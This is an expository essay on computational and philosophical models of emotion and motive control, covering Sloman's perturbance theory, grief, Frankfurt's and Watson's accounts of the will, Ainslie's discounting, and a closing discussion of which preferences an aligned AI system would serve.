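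Suppose *g* · *s* is 0.5 during contact and *k* is 0.2. Anger rises to about 2.5 times its original level after three units of time in contact, then falls to about 1.35 times the original after three more without contact, so the agent is still slightly more aggressive than before. Anger therefore keeps a brief record of recent contact, which is roughly what ACRES lacked.

Scheutz varied how strongly the agents were attracted to water and to one another, and counted how many were alive after 10,000 cycles, averaged over 40 runs. A group of angry agents had the highest average, and he concluded that the capacity for anger was useful for survival in these environments. The experiment demonstrates the method clearly but is only weak evidence that anger helps. The difference had a *p*-value just under 0.09, above his 0.05 threshold, and it came from the best of many combinations of settings. The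 best of many noisy results tends to look better than it really is.

Scheutz also reports that agents with simple emotional control did much better than planning agents in tasks such as foraging and collecting objects, but only in surroundings with little structure and when he counted the resources deliberation used. The planning agents could search for routes, detect errors and manage several goals. The result agrees with the nursery example, in which a nursemaid that plans for three minutes loses a baby with two minutes left. But it is evidence for fast reactions that take little computation in general, and a designer could build those without calling them emotions.

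Such states might also arise without a designer. Scheutz's *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments* reports that simulated evolution favoured primitive forms of "fear", "anger", "hunger" and "thirst" in certain environments. Real animals might therefore have evolved similar states because they were useful. Sloman could accept this, since his thesis concerns the disturbances that useful mechanisms cause.

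### Learning which goal should come first

*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that emotion changes the relative priority of an agent's goals. The researchers trained agents in a game on a grid of nine squares. One square held a fruit tree and another held a box of one to three batteries. An agent started with six points of energy and used one with every action. A battery restored its energy, and fruit earned points for achievement. The game ended when the agent ran out of energy or asked for help.

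The agent had two parts. The inner part learned how to act for any given balance between achievement and energy, and Liu and colleagues then held it fixed. The outer part used the current state to choose the balance, expressed as two weights that add up to 1. Training rewarded the outer part only for keeping the agent alive.

A simplified example shows how the weights change behaviour. Suppose going for a battery is worth 2 for achievement and 8 for energy, while picking fruit is worth 5 and −1. With weights of 0.1 for achievement and 0.9 for energy, the battery scores 7.4 and the fruit −0.4. With the weights reversed, the battery scores 2.6 and the fruit 4.4, so the agent picks the fruit.

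The outer part learned to change the weights in sensible ways. In a typical game, it put nearly all the weight on energy until the agent had collected a battery, then moved it to achievement, and moved it back as energy ran low. When it put almost all the weight on achievement, there were no batteries left to collect 93 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues compared this agent with several others over 200,000 games:

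| Agent | Average steps survived | Average fruits collected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |
| Learned priorities | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| Energy first while any battery remains | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Equal weights throughout | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Energy first at three points or fewer | 11.81 | 1.47 |

Changing the priorities clearly helped, since even the best fixed weights gave 12.88 steps. Learning them helped less, as a one-line rule about batteries came within half a step of the learned priorities. Agents using the rule also asked for help in every game, while agents with learned priorities asked in only 64 per cent, which may account for some of the gap.

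The agent trained directly to survive did best, averaging 16 steps. An agent that used each battery at the last possible moment would survive 6 + 5*n* steps with *n* batteries, which also averages 16 if one, two and three batteries are equally likely. Liu and colleagues explain that the agent with learned priorities can choose only among the behaviours its inner part already has, and they prove that the resulting loss shrinks to zero if those behaviours include the best ones. They point out that this agent collected far more fruit, but fruit did not count towards the goal they had given its outer part. Adding safety as a third objective gave a similar result, with 14.81 steps for learned priorities and 16.26 for direct training.

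Liu and colleagues say that their "emotional preference" is a way of setting priorities, not a model of human emotion. By Sloman's standards, it is a preference that depends on the situation. The agent also doesn't need Simon's interrupt, because it reconsiders its priorities at every step and the game pauses while it does so. To test the interrupt, an experimenter would have to keep the game running while the agent decides, and compare an agent that can break off its deliberation with one that has to finish.

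## Supervising control itself, and how it fails

The outer part of Liu and colleagues' agent changed the inner part's priorities, but nothing in the agent checked whether the outer part was choosing them well. People can sometimes make that kind of check. A woman who has spent an hour comparing two nearly identical kettles may notice what she is doing, stop, and buy the cheaper one. Sloman's group used the term "meta-management" for the processes that monitor, evaluate and redirect a person's own deliberation. They also thought that a characteristic failure of meta-management explains much of what happens in grief, infatuation and worry.

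### The CogAff schema

The group's Cognition and Affect project, which began in 1991, set out to compare many possible minds, natural and artificial. Sloman devised the CogAff schema as a grid for describing them. Its columns are perception, central processing and action, and its rows are the reactive layer, the deliberative layer and meta-management. Here is how a person cooking for a guest might fill the nine boxes:

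| | Perception | Central processing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | feels heat on her hand | produces an urge to pull away | pulls away |
| Deliberative | recognises that the sauce is too thin | compares boiling it down with adding flour | follows the steps of the remedy she chose |
| Meta-management | sees that her guest is getting anxious | notices that she has fussed over the sauce for too long | puts on a cheerful voice |

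The schema lists the kinds of parts a mind might have rather than specifying a design, and a particular mind can lack some of them. An insect may have only the parts in the reactive row, while a chess program deliberates a great deal with almost no perception.

H-CogAff is the version Sloman proposed for humans. It fills every row and adds motive generators, alarms, and an attention filter that protects the upper two layers from the reactive one. Beaudoin and colleagues call the middle layer "management" because it interprets situations and schedules its own work as well as deliberating. They warn that the usual diagram should not be read as showing sharp boundaries between functions or a matching set of layers in the brain. This warning is sensible, but it makes the architecture harder to test, since damage to one brain area need not remove one layer.

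### From a motive to an action

Suppose the nursemaid has this architecture and is organising the rescue at the ditch when the second baby's battery runs low. The motive of recharging that baby would pass through these steps:

1. A nanny reports the low charge, and a motive generator in the reactive layer creates the motive.
2. Another reactive mechanism gives the motive an insistence of 0.8, as before.
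3. The filter, with its threshold at 1, keeps the motive out for two minutes. The motive then surfaces, which means that management begins to consider it.
4. Management checks the facts. The baby has eight minutes left, and the only nanny is just finishing the rescue. Management adopts the goal.
5. Management plans a route to the recharge point and schedules the trip for when the nanny is free.
6. The nursemaid sends the order, and the nanny's own reactive processes steer it around obstacles.

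An alarm could disrupt any of these steps. For instance, while planning the route, the nursemaid may realise that it runs through a crowd of violent babies. Beaudoin and colleagues assume that an alarm can change how management works as well as what it works on, perhaps by making it more vigilant or less thorough.

### What a supervisor can do

Suppose two nannies are free, one closer and the other with a fuller battery, and management can't decide between them. It favours the closer nanny, remembers the battery, favours the other nanny, remembers the distance, and goes back to the first. Each comparison is reasonable, so management has no reason to stop. To notice that it is going in circles, the agent needs a record of its recent thinking and a process that inspects the record. A crude rule would be enough, such as taking whichever option is ahead once each has led twice and no new information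 has arrived. If each comparison takes ten seconds, this rule ends the deliberation after 40 seconds.

Beaudoin and Wright listed several patterns of this kind, including oscillation between decisions, digression, and "maundering", which means rambling about a problem without making progress.

Meta-management can also postpone a decision. It might tell management to leave the third baby's injury alone until the rescue is over. Or it can change the filter's threshold. If it raises the threshold from 1 to 3 during the rescue and then fails to lower it, the battery will not interrupt until 2 minutes 40 seconds remain, which is too late for a three-minute trip. (A second supervisor might catch the mistake, but it would need supervising too.)

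### How a supervisor is overruled

Meta-management has little information about what it supervises. It works from a partial record of management's activity, because examining a full one would take about as much effort as the original thinking. It has even less information about the reactive layer. It therefore usually detects an unwanted motive only after the motive has interrupted, as when a man tells himself not to think about his ex-wife because he has already started to.

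Adjusting the threshold also gives only limited control over which motives get through. For example, a woman in a meeting will hear that afternoon whether her father's tumour is malignant. She can do nothing about it before then, so she decides to put the worry off. If the worry has an insistence of 6, the motive of answering her manager's question has 3, and the motive of leaving if the fire alarm rings has 9, a threshold of 2 lets all three through. A threshold of 7 blocks the worry but also blocks the question. No threshold can admit the question and block the worry, as she wants, because the worry is more insistent.

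A threshold of 2 would work if she could lower the worry's insistence to 1, but in H-CogAff she can't do this at will. Reactive mechanisms set the insistence by a rough rule, something like "danger to a parent is serious", and her decision to wait until the afternoon doesn't change the rule.

A designer could let the supervisor silence warnings, much as postponing a goal quietens its alarm in Norman and Long's warehouse agent. But the supervisor might then silence a warning it has misjudged. If the nursemaid wrongly concludes that a baby is safe and sets the warning's insistence to zero, the baby can crawl to the edge without the warning interrupting the nursemaid. Preventing the supervisor from changing insistence protects the agent from such mistakes, but warnings the supervisor has rightly dismissed keep coming back.

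### Perturbance

The woman in the meeting is in the state that Sloman's group called perturbance. An agent is in this state when:

- it has motives insistent enough to get past the filter or to use up some of management's capacity,
- these motives tend to disturb or steer what management is doing, and
- meta-management would find it hard to prevent this even if it tried.

The example needed only a rough rule for insistence, a filter with a threshold, and a supervisor that cannot set insistence at will. Perturbance is therefore a by-product, as Sloman argued many emotional states are. He and Croucher compared it to thrashing, in which a computer with too many tasks for its memory gets little done because it spends its time moving data in and out.

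Beaudoin and colleagues conclude that certain classes of agent will necessarily be subject to perturbance. The argument supports this for agents whose insistence is outside their supervisor's control, but it doesn't establish how far that is true of people. *Perturbance*, a set of slides on the theory by Beaudoin, Hyniewska and Hudlicka, lists "How is insistence managed?" among its open questions.

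A disturbance can be milder than an interruption. The woman may follow the whole meeting, but more slowly, because the worry takes up some of her capacity. The motive doesn't have to matter to her either. Beaudoin and colleagues give the extreme case of an earworm, a tune that keeps coming to mind although it is neither important nor urgent.

Perturbance is a disposition, like the lasting jealousy that Sloman described, because the last condition concerns what would happen if the agent tried to regain control. If the fire alarm rings, the woman may think only about getting her staff out, but she is still in a state of perturbance, and the worry returns once she is in the car park with nothing to do. Simon's theory covers the interruptions but, as Beaudoin and colleagues point out, it does not include this underlying disposition.

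Conversely, an interruption alone is not perturbance. In *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, the philosopher Dan Lloyd describes trying to write about the group's 1996 paper on grief while his one-year-old daughter practised opening and closing a cabinet door. The paper had made him think about losing someone he loved, and when he looked at her, he felt a pang of love and stopped thinking about the paper. He offers this as an example of perturbance, but whether it strictly was depends on whether he could have gone back to the paper if he had tried.

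This state has had several names. Sloman and Croucher called it "emotion" in 1981. Beaudoin introduced "perturbance" in 1994 to avoid arguments about what "emotion" should mean, and Sloman later called it "tertiary emotion". Beaudoin and colleagues then went back to "perturbance" for the same reason.

### Grief as reorganisation

In their 1996 paper, Wright and colleagues used grief to show what the architecture could explain. They started from bereaved people's own accounts. Memories of the dead person intrude on mourners' thoughts. Mourners resist some beliefs because they are painful, find ways to cope, and have wishes about the grief itself.

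The explanation centres on what the group called an attachment structure. In a recent book draft, *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?*, Beaudoin describes it as a set of preferences, expectations, plans and motive generators that all concern one person. It builds up through repeated interaction and spreads throughout the mind.

Suppose a man's wife has died after thirty years of marriage. He learned of her death in a moment, but the attachment structure is still there. When he reads something funny, a generator produces the motive of telling her. The motive gets through the filter because anything to do with her was always highly insistent, and during management he discovers again that he can't tell her. An hour later he reaches for two cups. Meta-management cannot delete the generators, so he has to unlearn them one by one, which requires a lot of thinking about her and keeps the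 motives active. Wright and colleagues therefore described grief as an extended reorganisation of the mind, with repeated and painful perturbance.

This explains why grief takes over a person's thoughts and can last for months after they have fully accepted the facts. It also explains why a busy morning at work can relieve it only until lunchtime.

The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Maria Miceli (1996), in a commentary with the same title as Lloyd's, thought this account more specific and explanatory than most psychological models of grief. But they argued that the idea of perturbance would be too narrow if it meant only disturbed attention, and that treating grief mainly as a loss of control over thought could misrepresent it. They also objected that the analysis reduces grief's role to a need for cognitive reorganisation and neglects its other emotional and motivational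 functions. For example, grief may bring friends to a mourner's side or express a loyalty she wants to keep.

They also criticised the paper's notion of self-control. It causes trouble in the case of a widow who visits her husband's grave every Sunday because she wants to think about him. The definition of perturbance still applies to her, since it depends only on what would happen if she tried to stop. But this means attributing a failure of control to someone who is not trying to control anything and might be ashamed if she did manage to stop.

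Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Response to the Commentaries*, addressed doubts that information processing could explain so much. They used the term as engineers do when designing software to control an aircraft, and claimed that information-processing states in a suitable architecture can have all the causal powers that pain and pleasure require. They admitted that this was not obvious and left defending it for another occasion.

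Even if that reply is right, grief could still have the functions that Castelfranchi and Miceli found missing. In their 2020 paper, Beaudoin and colleagues move some way towards the critics. They broaden perturbance to include effects on how a person thinks and what he shows other people, and they argue that signalling and recognising perturbance, including grief, matter in evolution. Yet they also maintain that perturbance has no function. Both claims can hold if other people merely make use of a by-product, as a hiker might use the smoke from a distant chimney to find a village. But if visible grief brought mourners help, and natural selection favoured those who showed it for that reason, grief would have acquired a function, even if it began as a by-product.

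### The pain of grief

Wright and colleagues set conscious experience aside. Lloyd thought they had conceded too much, since they had drawn on people's reports of what grief is like and had explained much of that experience. Margaret Boden, a philosopher who had written on computational theories of personality since the 1960s, defended the omission in another commentary. She pointed out that mourners often describe grief in terms of control and disposition, not pure sensation. Beaudoin quotes her commentary in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, a post on his newsletter luccogzest.

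Lloyd thought the analysis had left the pain unexplained. He suggested that emotional pain arises when a very insistent motive meets "a vacuum where a plan should be". The widower wants his wife back more than anything else, and management cannot even begin to make a plan for getting her back. The missing plan might also explain why such pain is hard to describe, because the state partly lacks content.

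The suggestion is ingenious, but these two ingredients don't seem to be enough to produce grief. A reader may long to know how an unfinished novel would have ended, and no plan could help her find out, but she is more likely to feel frustrated than bereaved. If the longing became so insistent that she thought of nothing else, she would be obsessed, but it isn't clear that she would grieve.

Lloyd also noted that people suffer a second time when they discover that they can do nothing about the cause of their suffering. Wright and colleagues agreed that the architecture would have to accommodate this and took on the task of showing how. Meta-management is the natural place to start, since it could detect that every attempt at a plan has failed and generate a second-order motive in response. The group had set aside the question of whether the agent would suffer from that motive.

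### Love, worry and sleepless nights

Beaudoin and colleagues apply the same analysis to limerence, the attraction phase of romantic love, in which a person is building an attachment structure rather than dismantling one as in grief. One diarist they quote, from the psychologist Dorothy Tennov's research, complains that "every thought winds back to you no matter how hard I try". She could complain of this only because she was monitoring her thoughts and trying to redirect them. Both states can last for months without being illnesses.

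Limerence also makes it harder to claim that perturbance has no function. Beaudoin and colleagues accept that limerence makes mating more likely and that producing it in a desired partner is an advantage. They could answer that the function belongs to the mechanisms of attachment, and that the intrusive thoughts are a side effect. But they also suggest that the thoughts themselves contribute to these benefits, because a person who visibly can't think about anything else gives convincing evidence of commitment.

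Psychologists often group worry and rumination together as "repetitive thought". Edward Watkins favoured the term partly because it did not presuppose a theory. Beaudoin and colleagues reply that without a theory the term covers too much. A man who rehearses his wedding speech ten times is thinking repetitively, but he can stop when the taxi arrives. If he lies awake afterwards and can't stop going over one bad joke, he is experiencing perturbance. Beaudoin and colleagues also class obsessions and compulsions as perturbance, along with addictions, in which a motive controls behaviour as well as attention.

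Perturbance may also reinforce itself. Repeatedly recalling something makes it easier to remember, which is among the best-documented findings in psychology. Beaudoin's explanation, still a hypothesis, is that the brain treats each attempt at recall as a sign that the information is relevant. If so, someone in love who keeps going over a conversation would mark it as relevant each time, and it would come to mind more easily the next day.

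The most practical application is to insomnia. At night, management has little else to occupy it. Beaudoin and colleagues suppose that tiredness makes a motive harder to postpone, and that an insistent motive works as a signal to delay sleep. Beaudoin used these ideas to develop a technique in which a person lying in bed pictures a series of unrelated things, such as a canoe, a birthday cake and a lighthouse. The images are meant to keep worries out and to imitate the disjointed thoughts of someone falling asleep.

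Beaudoin and colleagues leave open whether thorough experiments will support the technique. Even success would be only weak evidence about perturbance, because any absorbing distraction might help. Comparing the technique with an equally absorbing continuous story would show whether the disjointedness matters, but not whether people have a filter, or a supervisor that cannot set insistence.

### The lack of distinctive predictions

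An explanation in these terms can easily become circular. If an insistent motive is one that tends to capture attention, then "he keeps thinking about her because the motive is insistent" adds little to the observation that he keeps thinking about her. The architecture avoids this only if a researcher can change insistence, the threshold and supervision independently.

If they are, the theory makes predictions. Suppose a mourner's grief has an insistence of 6, an unpaid bill 4 and mild hunger 3. Work that raises the threshold from 2 to 5 should shut out the bill and the hunger but not the grief. Weakening the attachment should reduce thoughts of the dead person without affecting thoughts of the bill. An experimenter could interrupt people at random moments during easy and difficult work and ask what was on their minds. If difficult work shut out the grief but let the bill through, the version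 of the theory with a single threshold would be wrong.

However, Beaudoin and colleagues allow different filtering rules for different subjects, so that a threat to one's child might always get through. They also allow that the mind may never explicitly represent how insistent a motive is, and that a motive may influence thought without interrupting it. All of this may be true of people, but it means the theory could fit almost any result of the experiment.

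They reply that the design-based method puts explanation before prediction, and they link psychology's replication crisis to its narrow focus on prediction. This is a fair defence of the 1996 paper, which claimed to show only how a mind could lose control of its attention. Boden accepted it as such an account and called it "potentially testable". The defence is less persuasive for the later claim that obsessions and compulsions must have perturbance at their core, because that claim is about actual people and needs evidence about them.

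### NML1 and MINDER1

Castelfranchi and Miceli also observed that nobody had formalised or implemented this architecture as fully as belief-desire-intention programs. The group had chosen to make its designs "broad and shallow", combining many capabilities but implementing most of them only crudely (Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright, 1994, *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes*). A deep model of planning alone could not show perturbance, because it would have no unwanted motives to disturb the planner.

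In his 1994 doctoral thesis, Beaudoin developed the nursemaid into a broad design called NML1. He based it on the Procedural Reasoning System, an early belief-desire-intention program, and added mechanisms for generating, filtering and managing goals. He ended by suggesting ways to study perturbance as a consequence of this sort of goal processing, so NML1 provided a setting for the theory but did not test it.

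Wright and Sloman (1997) describe Ian Wright's MINDER1 as a partial implementation of the architecture, running in a complex and changing simulated world. They report that perturbance can emerge in it from the interaction of its parts. This is the best support for the claim that an agent can get into such a state without a component dedicated to producing it. One working example is enough to establish the claim, since it is only about what is possible.

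It leaves the stronger claims unproved. To show that perturbance is an unavoidable side effect of good design, a researcher would need to compare MINDER1 with a version whose supervisor can set insistence. If that version avoided perturbance and lost no more babies than MINDER1, perturbance would look like a fixable design flaw.

The programmer also partly chooses how much pressure such an agent is under. Sloman and Poli, describing the toolkit the group developed for building agents of this type, say they were mainly concerned with simulated time, not real time. In simulated time, the programmer decides how much thinking the agent can do between one event and the next, and so can overload it or avoid overloading it.

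MINDER1 is even further from showing that people grieve in the way Wright and colleagues proposed. An agent with too many urgent reports is overloaded, but it has not lost anyone it was attached to. According to Beaudoin and colleagues, researchers had implemented many models within the H-CogAff framework by 2020, but detailed models of grief and limerence still "could be developed". A program that grieved in Wright and colleagues' sense would first have to spend a long time building its plans and motive generators around one particular baby, then lose that baby and go on generating motives to look after it.

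## Judging whether many motives make one agent

The woman who can't stop worrying during her meeting would probably say that the worry won't let her concentrate, as if the wish to concentrate were her own and the worry came from somewhere else. Yet in the architecture Sloman's group proposed, reactive mechanisms produce the worry, meta-management produces the attempt to postpone it, and both are parts of her. This leaves open whether she has changed her mind or lost control of herself if she walks out to phone the hospital.

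Whether many motives make one agent depends on the sense in which a whole person acts when her behaviour comes from many motives. It also depends on whether the part that manages the others is just another competitor. Philosophers worked on both problems long before anyone built an agent with several motives.

### Plato's divided soul

In the *Republic* (about 375 BC), Plato argued that the soul must have separate parts because its desires conflict. His premise is that the same thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object. He deals with some apparent exceptions. A man who stands still and waves his arms is at rest in one part and moving in another. A spinning top stays still along its axis while its edge goes round. An archer seems to push and pull his bow at once, but he pushes with one hand and pulls with the other.

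Wanting something and refusing it are also opposites, and some thirsty people refuse to drink. Thirst in itself is only a desire for drink, so something else in the soul must hold them back. Plato says this resistance comes from reasoning, so he separates reason from appetite.

Plato adds a third part of the soul, spirit, with the story of Leontius, who notices some corpses at the place of execution. Leontius longs to look at them, but he is disgusted with himself and covers his face. Then he gives in, runs up to the bodies and tells his eyes to take their fill. Because Leontius is angry with his own desire, Plato concludes that anger is not one of the appetites. He argues that it is not reason either, because small children are full of anger long before they can reason.

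The argument shows that an agent which both seeks and refuses the same drink must have some internal structure, though perhaps very little. A top, for example, is a single object with an axis and an edge. The driver caught between 20 and 30 metres per second needed only two feedback loops, neither of which had beliefs or a character. The argument also doesn't settle how many parts there are. Suppose a thirsty man refuses iced water because it hurts a bad tooth. Avoiding pain seems as much an appetite as drinking does, so appetite would itself have to be divided. Plato called his premise a hypothesis and said that if it proved false, everything he had drawn from it would fall too.

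Plato needs a further argument to show that reason ought to rule. He says that reason is wise and looks ahead on behalf of the whole soul, whereas thirst is only a desire for drink. This does distinguish a part that manages the others from one that merely competes with them. But a part that can look after the whole has to understand thirst, danger, shame and the future, which makes it almost as capable as the person it belongs to.

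### The little man in the head

Minsky (2005), in *The Self*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on the problem with explaining behaviour by a homunculus, a little man in the brain who takes in everything from the senses and gives all the orders to the muscles. The little man's behaviour then needs explaining too, and if we explain it by another little man in his head, the explanation never ends.

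Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought the idea of a single inner Self survives because it seems to answer every question. If someone asks how memory works, for example, we can say that the Self knows how to recall whatever is relevant. Minsky quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who insisted that if a community of computers lives in his head, somebody had better be in charge, and "it had better be Me".

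In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett argued that homunculi are harmless as long as each one is less intelligent than the whole it helps to explain. A theorist may divide a mind into specialists, divide each specialist into less intelligent ones, and continue until the jobs are simple enough for a machine. Minsky had reached a similar view by building things. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) quotes his account of a late-1960s robot that looked at a structure of children's blocks and built a copy. Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students had to write hundreds of small programs, including Move, See and Grasp, before they had a working "Builder".

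Dividing a mind into parts doesn't always explain its abilities. Minsky also describes a woman called Joan with a business self that favours profit, an ethical self that favours her ideals and a social self that wants to please her friends. Whichever self is in control may claim that its goals are those of the "genuine" Joan. These selves share most of her skills and common sense, so they can't explain how she acquired them. At most, they explain why she makes different decisions at work and at a party.

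A management layer that "assesses motives, plans and decides" could easily be a homunculus, depending on what the designer puts inside it. The rule for ending the nursemaid's hesitation between two nannies avoids this problem because it only has to count, without understanding nannies or babies. A planner that searches through possible routes avoids it too, because each step of the search is mechanical. But H-CogAff's upper layers also include abilities such as noticing that a guest is getting anxious, which nobody in Sloman's group had broken down into simpler jobs.

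A program that runs without help, such as MINDER1, can't have a little man hidden inside it. That is no longer guaranteed when a person does some of the work, as Norman did when he simulated his agent's sensing and planning by hand. The guarantee also fails, in a different way, when one component is about as capable as the whole agent. In Hu and Ying's design, a language model does the central planning. That may be good engineering, but the driver and monitor around the model then explain little of the agent's intelligence.

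The woman's problem remains even if the management layer is made entirely of simple parts. A theorist can use Dennett's condition to explain her attempt to concentrate, but the condition gives no reason to count that attempt, rather than the worry, as what she really wants.

### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires for things, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain desires. He uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be one's will.

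Not all second-order desires are volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them better. The doctor wants to have the desire but doesn't want it to lead to action, and may take precautions to prevent that.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts, all with the same irresistible craving:

| Addict | What he wants his will to be | How he stands to his craving |
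|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | the desire to abstain | it moves him against his will |
| Wanton | he has no preference | it is simply the stronger desire |
| Willing | the desire for the drug | he would revive it if it faded |

The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he sides with the desire to abstain. This makes that desire more truly his own, and he can say without contradiction that a force other than himself makes him take the drug. The wanton may have the same two desires, and may be very clever at obtaining the drug, but he does not care which desire wins. Frankfurt thinks that all non-human animals and very young children are wantons, and that only a creature with second-order volitions is a person.

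On this account, supervision alone doesn't make an agent a person. The rule that stops the nursemaid's hesitation supervises other processes, but it involves no preference between the nannies, so a nursemaid with no other supervision would be a wanton. The woman in the meeting has a preference about which of her motives should guide her, and Frankfurt would say this is why the worry seems alien to her.

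Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is just another desire. Adding it to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them special status. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails, and a third-order desire would only raise the same problem a level up.

Frankfurt anticipated this problem and wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson replied that this is either an arbitrary refusal to consider further orders or an admission that commitment, rather than higher-order desire, makes a desire the person's own. In the second case, a person can commit himself directly to a course of action, and the orders of desire become secondary.

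In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt argued that stopping need not be arbitrary. Someone adding up a column of figures can reasonably stop checking the total once she is confident that another check would give the same answer. Likewise, a person may stop reflecting when she finds no remaining conflict and expects none. This answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well, but Frankfurt also concedes much of Watson's point, because he relies here on the absence of conflict rather than the rank of the desire. A person might also be free of conflict only because somebody had brainwashed her.

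Watson's own account distinguishes wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing it. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends she would defend, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good life. She acts freely to the extent that these values move her. He thinks this account is closer to how people deliberate, since they usually ask which action is worth taking, not which of their desires they want to win.

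He calls his view Platonic because it traces value judgements and mere appetites to independent sources. To explain why values have authority, he argues that a person can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others. If she rejected them all, she would have no standpoint left and would cease to be an agent.

That shows that an agent must keep some values, but not that they always represent her better than her other motives do. Suppose a man judges, whenever he reflects calmly, that he should stay in accountancy, yet puts all his energy into a band he is absorbed in. His friends might reasonably say that the music expresses who he is and that his judgement is only what his parents told him. Watson later accepted that people can wholeheartedly embrace a course of action without judging it best.

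His objection to Frankfurt, that a motive gains no authority merely by being about other motives, still stands. More promising suggestions base the managing part's authority on what it does. For Plato, it takes the whole soul into account. On Bratman's planning theory, settled plans and policies hold a person's life together over time, which a passing craving does not. A designer could build a part that did either job. Philosophers still disagree about whether authority is just a matter of doing the job well. The brainwashed person is again the hard case, because her new plans might organise her life very efficiently.

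### Bargaining without a manager

In *Emotion as Motivated Behavior*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2005) describes a mind without a manager, in which all of a person's options compete in a single internal market with reward as the currency. He pictures a steam organ with a separate whistle for each kind of reward, played by a demon whose only instruction is to choose whatever promises the most sound, counting both loudness and duration and discounting later sounds.

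Everything depends on how the demon discounts. The usual hyperbolic formula is

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *A* is the size of a reward, *D* is the delay before it arrives, *k* sets how impatient the person is, and *V* is what the reward is worth to her now. Suppose that staying up to watch films is worth 60 to a woman at bedtime, while feeling rested is worth 100 the next day, and that *k* is 1 per day. At bedtime the films are worth 60 and the rest is worth 100 / 2 = 50, so she stays up. Ten days earlier, the films were worth 60 / 11 = 5.5 and the rest 100 / 12 = 8.3, so she intended to go to bed.

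Her preference changes half a day before bedtime, when both options are worth 40, even though she has learned nothing new about films or sleep. An exponential curve, which reduces value by the same proportion every day, would not produce this reversal. If value halved each day, the films would be ahead by 6 to 5 both at bedtime and ten days earlier.

The woman therefore has a succession of conflicting preferences, and no part of her has a permanent right to decide. Her interest in sleep can still win if she treats tonight's choice as a precedent. Suppose she believes that whatever she does tonight, she will also do on the next three nights:

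| Night | Value now of staying up | Value now of being rested the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 60 | 50 |
| Tomorrow | 30 | 33.3 |
| In two days | 20 | 25 |
| In three days | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 125 | 128.3 |

She now goes to bed, although tonight's films are still worth more to her than tonight's sleep. With only three nights in the series, the totals would be 110 for films and 108.3 for sleep, and she would stay up. Ainslie treats this as bargaining between a person's successive motives. Each night's interest in films gives way because this makes it believable that the later ones will too. The bargain collapses if she finds an exception she can believe in, such as that tonight is her birthday and "doesn't count". Tonight then drops out of the series, and she again prefers the films, at 60, to sleep, at 50.

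The evidence for the curve is good. Ainslie (2021) reports in *Elster's Eclecticism in Analyzing Emotion* that experiments have often found hyperbolic valuation of delayed rewards, though researchers still disagree about its exact shape. There is also some evidence that combining choices favours larger, later rewards. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) offered students a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, and more of them waited when one decision covered five weekly choices. Ainslie and John Monterosso (2003) found a similar effect in rats, which chose a larger, delayed drink of sugar water more often when each choice fixed the next three drinks. Exponential discounting doesn't predict this effect, because it makes every choice in the series favour the same option, so adding them up can't reverse the preference.

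Rats presumably don't think about precedents, so their behaviour supports the arithmetic more than the bargaining. In both experiments, the researchers guaranteed that one choice would determine the others, whereas only the woman's expectation connects her nights. Kirby and Guastello found a smaller effect when they merely suggested to students that their present choice might predict their later ones. That test is closer to the situation the theory describes, but it is far from showing that ordinary willpower works this way.

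The claim that there is no manager also needs some qualification. The demon chooses by a simple rule, but Ainslie gives it whatever ability to estimate rewards the whole person has, and says he does not model that ability further. To treat tonight as a precedent, the woman has to see which future nights resemble it and predict what she will do on them. By Dennett's test, Ainslie has explained how the demon chooses but still relies on a clever homunculus to forecast.

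Ainslie's market also requires the common scale that Beaudoin and Sloman rejected. He argues that any option must be comparable with any other that might replace it, and cites recordings from the brains of monkeys as they chose between food rewards. These recordings are good evidence about choices between foods, but much weaker evidence about whether a person's health and her friendships have a fixed rate of exchange.

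### Whose preferences a machine should serve

These disputes now matter in practice for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want. If a person is a coalition of processes, it is unclear which of them a machine should act on. A machine that infers the unwilling addict's wishes from his behaviour will bring him the drug, while one that follows Frankfurt or Watson will keep it from him. A machine that asks the woman when to switch off her films will get a different answer in the morning than at midnight.

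*Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (Kulveit, 2018) describes a model of the mind, based on active inference, in which many subsystems each track a variable, such as hunger or social status, and create a need for action when it departs from the level they predict. Kulveit thinks a utility function, a single scale that ranks every outcome, may describe these subsystems better than it describes the whole person. People trade money for shares fairly consistently, but the rates at which they trade between money, free time and friendship vary a good deal between situations.

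He distinguishes four things that "aligned with a person" could mean:

- The machine does what the person would approve of, without asking.
- It also asks the person questions and acts on the answers.
- It models the whole person, including how the conflicts inside her get settled.
- It tries to do what she wants, and has to work out for itself what that means.

A machine that asks a person questions can choose ones that bring out one subsystem or another. A machine that models the whole person and then gives the model more computing power may strengthen some parts faster than others, which would change the outcome of their conflicts. Kulveit also worries about machines that learn only from the part of the mind that talks. If that part is mostly occupied with social rules, the machine will learn the rules of the person's society and miss much of what she cares about.

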